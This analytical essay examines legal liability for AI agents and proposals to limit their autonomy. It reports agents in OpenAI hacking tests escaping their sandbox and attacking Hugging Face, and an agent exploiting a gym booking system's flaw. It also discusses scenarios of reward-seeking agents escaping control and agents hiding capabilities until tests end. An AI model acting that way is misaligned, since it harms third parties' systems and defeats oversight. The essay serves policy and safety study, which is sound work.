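Companies have already tried to avoid liability by blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger travelling after a grandmother's death asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot wrongly answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, and Air Canada refused the passenger's claim. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

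The Air Canada case is a weaker precedent for the rule of control than it looks. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings do not bind other courts.

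*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier can be liable along with the companies that use its software. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, was turned down every time, and sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense, because they had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. On this theory, a supplier that takes over a function the law regulates can be liable, and the employers remain liable too.

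No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join together in a claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday asked her on 10 November to break up the age group and to refuse wider classes covering race, sex and disability. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also argued that each of its more than 11,500 customer organisations decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. The judge will hear the motion on the age group on 9 March 2027.

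Workday's defence depends on who controls the decision, and the facts may support it. The employer has made the decision if it sets its own cut-off score and the software applies it, but Workday has made much of the decision if the software ranks applicants by criteria that no employer can see. Employers may find it harder to blame Workday in turn. Connecticut has barred them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

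### Paying only for carelessness

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her loss. She does not have to show that anyone intended the harm. A court can therefore judge an agent's developer by what its staff knew and did, without determining the agent's goal.

The American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for reasonable care in 1947. In its modern form, leaving out a precaution is careless if:

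B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. In the earlier example, the approval step costs the developer $50 million and prevents $80 million of expected harm, so leaving it out would be careless. A developer that kept the step would owe nothing if the disaster happened anyway.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would instead have to show that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or protected its system. Calo concedes that proving negligence is harder while nobody has settled what reasonable AI safety practice is, but he thinks negligence suits can still push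 companies towards better controls, as they have in computer security.

The law partly answers the complaint that outsiders can't see inside a developer's laboratory. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. The inference works because everyone knows what a car should do at a red light. It would also help the person who lost a place on the gym's waitlist, since a booking assistant plainly should not cancel other people's bookings. It would help much less if an agent managing a pension fund lost money on a trade that a sensible person might also have made.

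Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI is mostly like other products and that courts have dealt with similar problems before, so he rejects the common claim that AI is too unpredictable for existing law. For example, courts have found ways to decide medical malpractice cases even though nobody can be sure whether the patient would have recovered with better treatment. He therefore wants targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle. American courts generally hold makers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, so this change could make developers liable even when they were careful. He also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent, such as the buyer of a driverless car, from people who have no say, such as a hospital patient whose doctors use AI without telling her. The first group can bargain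 or walk away, so it is more reasonable to leave some of the risk with them.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, worries more about liability spreading. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that innovation in America tends to come from industries with limited liability, citing COVID vaccines, rocket launches and above all software. He points out that judges created most of America's strict product liability without any legislature voting for it, and that they could do the same to AI. He does not defend the present position for AI developers, because he doubts it can last. He considers a compromise, a safe harbour that would protect companies from lawsuits if they follow the industry's best practices. A company with a better idea could ignore those practices and insure itself instead.

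A safe harbour would make clear what developers have to do, which negligence law currently does badly. But a developer that qualified for it would have little reason to invent precautions not yet on its list of required ones, and Weil's main argument for strict liability was that it gives developers a reason to do so. Much would also depend on the quality of the list. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies most likely to help write it, and both ran hacking tests in 2026 without using monitoring they already had.

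In Andrew's case, negligence law could split the cost among several parties. Suppose the booking company spent $5,000 repairing the flaw and restoring its customers' bookings. The company was arguably careless itself. News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) reports that the flaw was in the software's authorisation checks, and *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026) notes that many small businesses have similar gaps. Andrew may have been careless if he could easily have made the agent ask before changing any booking. Anthropic may have been careless if a reasonable developer would have trained Claude not to exploit such flaws. The argument against Anthropic is stronger if the incident happened after late July 2026, when it found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

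If a court assigned 60% of the fault to the booking company, 25% to Andrew and 15% to Anthropic, the company would recover $1,250 from Andrew and $750 from Anthropic, and bear the other $3,000. A rule of control would make Andrew liable for the full $5,000, and strict liability for developers would make Anthropic liable for the full amount, although courts might reduce either sum because the company was also careless. Negligence matches payment to fault best, but a lawsuit against two defendants would cost far more than $5,000, so a cruder rule may serve victims better when the harm is small.

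### Computer crime without a human intruder

Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. For most offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, a person must have meant to get into a computer without permission.

| Offence | What the defendant must have intended | Fault required for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Access without authorisation | No damage needed |
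| Damaging a computer with harmful code | The damage | Intent |
| Recklessly damaging a computer | Access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| Causing damage and loss | Access without authorisation | None |

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that the third offence could apply to companies that test agents. A prosecutor could call a company reckless if it told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately switched off its safeguards and left it some connection to the internet. OpenAI did all of this in July 2026. Cohen and colleagues add that victims can sue for damages under the same Act, and that an executive order of June 2026 directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

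Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, recklessness is enough for the damage, but the unauthorised access must be intentional. OpenAI may have been reckless about whether its agents would get out, but it had put them in a sandbox to keep them in. Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. He argued that he had never intended any damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the Act required him to have intended only the unauthorised access, not the harm.

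The Morris decision would help to convict someone who sends an agent into a stranger's computer, where it does more damage than planned. It would help much less against someone whose agent enters a computer nobody sent it to, because Morris had designed his program to get into other people's machines. *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 case that Cohen and colleagues also cite, has the same limitation. The court allowed car owners to sue over a software update that had damaged their cars' systems, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose.

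Leonard Bailey, who used to lead cybersecurity work in the Justice Department's computer crime unit, says he would not consider a charge under the present Act. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks proving knowledge may get easier. He says only the first company whose agents gained unauthorised access could claim it hadn't known they might, and that after several incidents the next one would at least be "knowing".

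Kajunju has a good argument for recklessness or negligence but a weaker one for intent, because a company that knows its agents *might* break into something has not chosen to break in. A prosecutor's best evidence is probably what happened on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests. Even then, staff had reason to expect another escape, but they had no way to know that agents would attack Hugging Face.

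Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would "read like a criminal indictment" if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". American companies can be criminally liable for crimes that employees commit at work. But an AI agent isn't a person and can't commit a crime, so there is no crime to attribute to the company.

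Prosecutors had filed no charges against OpenAI by 13 October (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). A civil case may test similar questions sooner. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents about the attack, according to Axios.

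The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would lower the standard. It sets different tests for operators and developers (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so developers could face criminal punishment for carelessness. A company that tests its models for hacking skill would find it hard to deny knowing about the ability, so the case would depend on its safeguards. A badly written law could discourage companies from testing at all, although "should have known" limits what they would gain by not testing.

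Andrew would probably not be liable under the present American Act, if it applied in Melbourne, because he asked for a booking and did not tell the agent to break in. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) likewise distinguishes a person who knowingly exploits a flaw, which is a crime, from an agent that pursues its assigned goal by methods nobody authorised. Andrew would be more likely to be liable if he had watched the agent find the flaw and told it to carry on.

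### Contracts that pass the cost on

Whichever rule a court applies, a contract may change who ends up paying. Developers usually offer software "as is" and disclaim liability for what it does to the customer, as Ball describes. Another common term is an indemnity, in which the customer promises to reimburse the developer if somebody else sues. A disclaimer affects only the people who agreed to it, so the person who lost a place on the waitlist, who never accepted Anthropic's terms, could still sue the company. But if Andrew had agreed to an indemnity, Anthropic could require him to reimburse it, even under a law written to make developers pay.

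Dividing liability by contract is reasonable between two large companies with lawyers, because the one that can prevent a harm more cheaply can agree to bear it in return for a better price. It is less reasonable for a consumer or a small firm, which can't negotiate the terms or inspect the model. Ball acknowledges this imbalance and would let AI systems negotiate a separate contract for each use. A florist automating her orders might get terms under which the developer covers most losses, while a hospital would have to bear more of the risk. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and developers that took part would get protection from lawsuits.

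A reader of Ball's essay objected that the hard cases involve outsiders, who have no contract with anyone. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for them, but the two parties save money by promising outsiders as little as they can. Legislators would therefore have to set those amounts too, and they would then be deciding much of what liability law covers now. Ball himself says that his system is unsuitable for catastrophes.

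### Chains of agents

All of these rules are harder to apply when agents pass work to other agents. The trade-fair owner's agent might pass the travel booking to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's payment agent, and the card gets charged twice. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that most liability rules assume one developer, one deployer and one user. In this example, no person chose the combination of agents, because the first agent put it together as it worked.

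Srinivasan reviews the doctrines a court might apply. Product liability has rules for component makers, but they assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance. Employer liability depends on someone having authorised the act, and the owner may not know that the payment agent exists. Courts can also divide a loss between several wrongdoers, but only if they know what each one contributed, and most such systems keep no adequate record of messages between agents. AB 316 stops each company from blaming its AI's autonomy, but it doesn't stop them from blaming the other two companies' products.

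Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a similar problem in which a single user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Her request was lawful and too general to show that she knew what would happen. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the system's observable features as indirect evidence about the people behind it. How strongly the system pursues goals would indicate intent, how well it predicts consequences would indicate foresight, and its safety features would indicate reasonable care. Using safety features as evidence is promising because people choose them. Goal pursuit is less reliable evidence of intent, since researchers disagree about how to measure goal-directedness, and an agent can be persistent even if its developer never wanted the harm.

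Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a standard way to identify each agent and a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording the instructions, the output and the developer. Legislators could then presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. Logs would help most under a negligence rule, where a court has to find out who was careless. They would help less under a rule of control, because the victim can claim directly against the person or company at the top of the chain and leave it to recover the money from the others.

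Liability of any kind works only while agents have owners. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard suggest sorting AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and whether someone owns them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) compares a city's error-prone chatbot to a Pomeranian and a system that ranks emergency patients to a pit bull, both of which have owners who can pay. An open model that thousands of people have copied and modified is more like a fox, tolerated although nobody answers for every copy. A dangerous agent that earns its own money and creates further agents would be like a wolf, which medieval communities killed because it had no owner to sue.

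### Legal duties for the agent itself

An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employee has committed a wrong, and only someone with a legal duty can commit one. AI agents currently have no legal duties, so Andrew's agent committed no legal wrong for which he could be liable as an employer. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, the institute's Cullen O'Keefe proposes closing this gap by imposing duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. He mainly wants developers to design agents that refuse to break the law for the people they serve, and this requires a way to say when an agent has broken it.

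A simpler method is to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. Ohm does this by replacing "agent" with "employee", which gives a clear answer about a cancelled gym booking. O'Keefe thinks the comparison will become unreliable as agents become less like people. An agent may copy itself, erase its own memory or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury can't easily imagine a person doing these things. The comparison also doesn't work for new laws that apply only to AI, since no human could break them.

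One objection is that an agent has no money and nothing to fear from prison, so a duty imposed on it would deter nobody. Another is that the duty could help companies by making the agent look like the culprit, which is what Ferguson complained about. Both objections are weaker if an agent's breach automatically makes its principal liable, as an employee's breach does an employer. O'Keefe's proposal would then make people easier to sue. But legislators would have to create the duty and the principal's liability together, and decide who the principal is. For Andrew's agent, it could be Andrew, who set the task, or Anthropic, which trained the model.

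## Proposals to limit autonomy itself

Liability rules let a company build any agent whose damage it can afford to pay for. Four proposals from 2024 and 2025 would instead forbid or limit some agents before they harm anyone. The narrowest would forbid only agents that write and run their own code without limits, while the widest would also cap the computing power that goes into any AI model.

### No fully autonomous agents

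*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems by how much control they give the model over a program. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
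| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the program does |
| Multi-step agent | Which tools to use, when, how and for how long | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and what new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of the fifth level of autonomy, which they define as the ability to write and run code beyond constraints set in advance. At the fourth level, the trade-fair owner's agent could use her browser, card and website in any order. If a payment failed and none of these tools could fix the problem, the agent would have to give up or ask her. At the fifth level, it could write and run a new program to fix it.

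Their reason is that risk to people grows with the control people give up. Up to the fourth level, developers know what code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. They can't do this reliably for code that doesn't exist yet. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems.

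The claim about risk rests on judgement rather than measurement. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys and news reports, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy and safety, and reasoned about how each level of autonomy affects each value. They concluded that some benefits, including efficiency, also grow with autonomy, but they found no clear benefit in full autonomy. That finding is hard to reconcile with the popularity of programming agents, whose main job is to write and run code.

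Most programming agents work within some limits, so the ban might spare them. But OpenAI's agents also worked within limits until they got out and attacked Hugging Face. A useful ban would therefore have to require limits that hold, and Mitchell and colleagues call for better ways to check this. Stopping at the fourth level would still leave serious risks, since an agent connected to a bank account could empty it without writing new code.

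### Turning agency down inside the model

Boddy and Joseph would let developers keep building agents but would make those agents less agentic. They propose measuring a system's persistence, independence and rigidity of preferences separately, and adjusting each one inside the model.

As a language model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that reads one property off the list. For persistence, they might record the numbers while a model tries again after a failure and while it gives up, and then look for the direction in which the two sets differ. Software could then push the model along that direction:

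h → h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, v is the direction, and α sets how far to move h along v, and which way. Boddy and Joseph scale α so that one unit changes the probe's reading by one standard deviation. If a model's persistence is 1.5 standard deviations above the permitted level, the software sets α to about −1.5, checks the new reading and corrects any remaining error. They call these controls "agency sliders". Other researchers had already built similar sliders to change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

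Boddy and Joseph suggest requiring developers of high-risk agents to show before release that an agent stays within its limits even when testers try to push it past them. Regulators would set lower limits for more sensitive uses. An agent in critical infrastructure, for instance, might be allowed high persistence but little independence. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher measured autonomy, and developers would have to stop development or deployment above a fixed ceiling.

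The scheme is attractive because it applies however the agency arose. A developer could turn down persistence, whether trained in on purpose or acquired by accident, without changing the model's intelligence. Reading a model's internal state may also be harder for a deceptive model to defeat than watching its behaviour.

But nobody has shown that the sliders work, and Boddy and Joseph say the approach still needs testing. Persistence is much of what customers are paying for, and an agent on a low setting might keep getting stuck. Lowering a single slider to make an agent less persistent at breaking into a computer might also make it less persistent at booking a flight.

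### No long-term planners that could escape control

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes forbidding developers to build long-term planning agents capable enough to escape human control. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it predicts will better serve a given goal over a long period. Governments would also strictly control the resources needed to build the forbidden agents, and the proposal includes mandatory reporting.

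The argument is that an agent that learns by maximising a reward has a strong incentive to get people out of the way if they might withhold the reward. Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, explained on the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024 that a very advanced agent of this kind will be good at maximising reward, and that maximising reward requires eliminating threats to it. He added that a careful version of the argument needs several assumptions, including that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, that it can find out without giving up much whether tampering with its own reward would increase it, and that there is some way for it to take over.

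Cohen and colleagues think developers are unlikely to find this danger by testing. Giving the agent a real chance to escape is dangerous because the agent might escape, and a fake chance works only until an agent recognizes the trick and behaves well in order to pass. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that an agent could even behave well until a fixed date after its release.

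OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 support the first half of this dilemma, since the agents found a real way out and used it. The tests are weaker evidence for the second half, because the agents did not hide their capabilities. This would not reassure Cohen, who expects tests to work for years, through hundreds of papers, and then fail on the first system that recognises them.

Cohen suggests deciding which systems are too capable by listing the abilities an agent would need to escape and estimating how much computing it would take to train a model with them. Regulators could exempt any model trained with less. Cohen accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless systems, because nobody yet knows how to separate them precisely from dangerous ones.

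He would also exempt systems that purely imitate people. He argues that imitating an essay might take superhuman calculation, but the result is still an essay a person could have written. He concedes that somebody might retrain an imitator to use its hidden abilities for another purpose. The by-product claim raises a further difficulty. The definition covers algorithms *designed* to plan, so a model that learned to plan without anyone intending it might fall outside the ban unless regulators also looked at what it could do.

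### No combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's proposal is the broadest. He says developers should not build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence until they can guarantee that the systems are safe. He thinks systems with any two of the three properties are manageable with care. A driverless car lacks generality, a modest personal assistant lacks high intelligence, and a brilliant system that only answers questions lacks autonomy. None of these would face the strict liability he proposes for systems that have all three properties.

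That liability would fall on everyone involved in making and running a system, and executives could be personally liable, in some cases under criminal law. A judge could order a company to stop training or running a dangerous model. Aguirre expects most companies to give up on such systems once their leaders are at risk. He argues that liability could take effect quickly and that licensing would follow. Developers of the most capable systems would need to give numerical guarantees of safety before starting development.

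Aguirre adds two caps, which would apply to companies that train or host models but not to ordinary users. The first would limit the total computation behind a model's output, including its training, to 10²⁷ operations, at least ten times what the leading models of early 2025 took to train. The second would limit a running model to 10²⁰ operations a second. He estimates very roughly that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to handle text at human speed, so this cap would allow at least 10,000 times that, although models that reason at length need much more. He means the caps to prevent superintelligence, and they are too high to keep agents off the market. For anything short of superintelligence, he relies on liability and licences.

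Aguirre argues that the makers of a system with all three properties could neither predict it nor reliably stop it, because its goals and abilities would go beyond their own. He also argues that companies could use such a system to replace people wholesale. Making companies liable for combining the three properties would leave them free to compete on everything else.

### An AI that only predicts

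Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a co-author of the paper in *Science*, is trying to build an alternative called "Scientist AI". It would have no goals of its own, and would combine a model of the world with a system that answers questions about it by giving probabilities. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio looks for the cause of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

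*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. The first step is to rewrite the training data so that claims are separate from facts. If a printer's website says its banners are weatherproof, the data records that the website said so on a certain date. "The banners are weatherproof" is a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability. When people write about wanting money or wanting to live, the system should treat this as evidence about them, not as an example to copy.

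The second step is to train a network, the Predictor, to estimate how likely a statement is, given the data. For harder questions, another network called the Explainer suggests possible explanations, and the system averages over them. Suppose the owner asks whether a failed payment will fail again. The Explainer suggests that her card has expired, in which case the payment is certain to fail, or that the bank had a brief fault, in which case the chance is 20%. If the Predictor gives these explanations probabilities of 70% and 30%, the answer is:

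0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, whereas agentic training rewards a system for the effects of its actions. A prediction that a bank will collapse can come true because it makes customers panic. If developers rewarded a system for being right in such cases, it could learn to cause collapses. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training the Predictor only on a fixed set of data.

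The last step is a guardrail, for which the Predictor estimates the harm that an answer or action might do. The guardrail withholds the answer or action if:

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

Here p₁ is the chance of harm if the system goes ahead, p₀ is the chance if it holds back, and α is a limit that people choose. This α is unrelated to the one in the agency sliders. If going ahead would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, so with a limit of 2 the system gives no answer.

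Bengio and colleagues also offer a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. If, for example, it had to do so on 20 questions, with an independent one-in-ten chance on each, the chance of all 20 errors would be 1 in 10²⁰. Errors in a real network are not independent, so the argument requires that nothing in the training pushes them in the same harmful direction. The fixed data and the lack of rewards for consequences are supposed to ensure this.

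The proof covers only hidden goals, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built around the Predictor. Its standard is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the available data, so the guardrail could miss a danger that the data doesn't reveal. The paper lists what rewriting the data must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method for doing it.

By late 2026, Bengio's organisation had a theory and some experiments but no working product. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. It released the safety argument in July 2026, and its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), proposes experiments to test the argument's assumptions. Later that month, according to LawZero (2026), Nvidia donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. LawZero researchers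 have also tested existing language models and found that the models can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity. This is useful safety research, but it provides little evidence about whether Scientist AI will work.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI would first serve as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, blocking actions it rates as too likely to cause harm.

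### Putting a scaffold around a predictor

Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that a scaffold could turn Scientist AI into an agent. LawZero is researching agents built on the Predictor. It argues that the agency would then be in separate code that people can inspect, and that the guardrail would check what the code is about to do.

This works only while the guardrail is in place, and anyone with a copy of the Predictor could write a scaffold without one. Aguirre's proposal has the same problem. He admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or building ones that avoid questions about what to do, but a doctor choosing between treatments wants an answer to that kind of question.

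An agent built this way might get stuck as often as the agents of 2023 did, because the Predictor would not have been trained to act as an agent. But a better predictor would make fewer mistakes, and the scaffold could make up for some of the missing persistence by prompting it again after each failure.

LawZero's reply is stronger as an argument about responsibility than about safety. If the Predictor has no goals, the person who adds a scaffold can't blame hidden goals in the model. A developer that released the Predictor without a guardrail would share the blame, because Bengio and colleagues described the danger before anyone had built the system.

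### Useful work and determined rivals

A predictor can identify the flight least likely to be late, but the trade-fair owner still has to book it. Aguirre replies that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. He thinks scientists with tools like this could make enormous progress without handing their work to an agent.

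Cohen has designed an agent for some of the jobs that tools can't do. It would talk to a person in a sealed room and care only about rewards it received before the conversation ended. When the person pressed a button to leave, the conversation would end before the door opened, so the agent would gain nothing by influencing the world outside. It could help draft a research plan but couldn't run a warehouse, and Cohen accepts that being cut off from the economy would make it inconvenient for many uses. The two narrower proposals would suit the owner better because they would still let an agent run her errands within limits.

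Aguirre concedes that larger benefits, such as cures, would take longer to arrive, and calls this "a real cost". He argues that people can always build more powerful systems later but can't undo a catastrophe. This is a good reason to wait if the risk is substantial, but a poor one for somebody who thinks the risk is tiny or who will die before the cure arrives.

Rivals are a harder problem, because a company that sells only predictors may lose its customers to one that sells agents, and a ban in one country would not stop developers in another. Aguirre answers that countries are racing to build something that would take power from them rather than give it to them. He wants China and the United States each to decide, in its own interest, not to build superintelligence, and then to sign a verifiable agreement. Cohen also suggests treaties and, if diplomacy fails, restricting other countries'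 access to the necessary hardware.

Aguirre cites as a precedent that no army has bred genetically engineered soldiers, though one probably could. He adds that armies have chosen not to, and that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from getting technology they badly want. So his plan depends on persuading governments that such systems are bad for the governments themselves, and it could fail if either country came to believe it could control one.

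LawZero doesn't need its rivals to refrain from building agents, because its first product is meant to be a guardrail for those agents. But a guardrail has to identify what an agent is about to do. If companies can train agents that are much more capable than LawZero's predictors, the guardrail may fail to detect the most dangerous plans.

### When approval becomes a formality

Any proposal that keeps people in control has to deal with their tendency to stop paying attention. If an agent asks its user for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous request will come about once every five days, after roughly a thousand harmless ones. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right. Their proposal is among the most vulnerable to this problem, because it allows multi-step agents as long as people keep some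 control. Cohen's ban is the least vulnerable, because it would stop the most dangerous agents from existing.

Aguirre doesn't want to rely on attention alone. He writes that people should make the important decisions, and that whatever a system does by itself should be limited by a guarantee, meaning a figure for how likely something is to go wrong and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers provide such guarantees in other dangerous industries. He hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that people can always shut a system down. For now, such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

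A guardrail could also help by choosing which requests people see. If it sent the user only the riskiest 1% of requests, and these included 90% of the dangerous ones, she would get two a day instead of 200. About one in eleven would be dangerous, so she would have good reason to read them. The remaining dangerous requests, about one every 50 days, would go through without human review.

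## Whether autonomy can be defined, measured and enforced in law

A legal limit on autonomy needs a definition that a court could apply to a real product and a measurement that an inspector could repeat. Feng and colleagues offer the most practical definition so far, which sorts agents by the role left to the user. An inspector can observe that role without knowing what goes on inside the model.

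### Five roles for the user

The five roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Suppose the trade-fair owner hires a programmer to fix the payment form on her website, and the programmer uses a coding agent. The model and its tools could be the same in every row of this table.

| Programmer's role | What the coding agent does | What the programmer does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests a line of code when she asks | Plans the repair and writes most of it |
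| Collaborator | Writes tests while she rewrites the form | Edits the agent's work or takes it over |
| Consultant | Plans and writes the repair, and asks what she prefers | Comments on the work but doesn't edit it |
| Approver | Does the whole job, stopping only when stuck or before a serious step such as publishing | Says yes or no |
| Observer | Repairs the form and publishes it | Reads the log, and can switch the agent off |

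Operators are easy to distinguish from observers, but the user roles between them overlap. An agent asks a consultant what she wants, and asks an approver to confirm a choice it has already made. "Shall I accept cards from abroad?" could be either kind of question, so a company could move its product down an autonomy level by rewording a few prompts.

The programmer can also change the level of autonomy halfway through the job. If she gives Claude Code standing permission to run the website's tests, and one of the test scripts also publishes the site, she becomes an observer of the most serious step, perhaps without noticing. Someone who leaves a collaborative agent running overnight is also an observer while she sleeps.

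Feng and colleagues place an agent at the highest level of autonomy only if its user has no way to intervene except an emergency off-switch, so a company could keep its agent below that level by adding a comment box. Their definition of a user is a bigger problem for legislators, because it includes other AI agents. If a second agent approves everything a coding agent does, the coding agent has an approver even though no person has looked at the work, so a statute would have to require a human approver.

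To make the levels enforceable, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give a working copy of its agent to an independent body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, along with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent never acts above a certain level. The body would run its own private tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with its current model, tools and environment. Some of the institutions this would require are already taking shape. California has passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

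A change to the agent's tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate. This is sensible, because a coding agent that gains access to a customer database can do new kinds of damage. But programmers often add tools to their agents, and few would wait for an inspection. Certificates would work much better for an agent that a bank sets up once and doesn't change than for one on a programmer's laptop.

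### Why task length is the wrong measure

The best-known measurement of agents is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

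P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about an hour and a half, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. These figures imply a β of about two thirds. On that curve, an agent would complete one in five of the tasks that take a person 96 hours, and its 99% horizon would be under a minute. The 99% figure is a rough extrapolation, because METR would need many more short tasks to measure 99% horizons and doesn't report them. But anyone deciding whether to let an agent use a bank account unsupervised should care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

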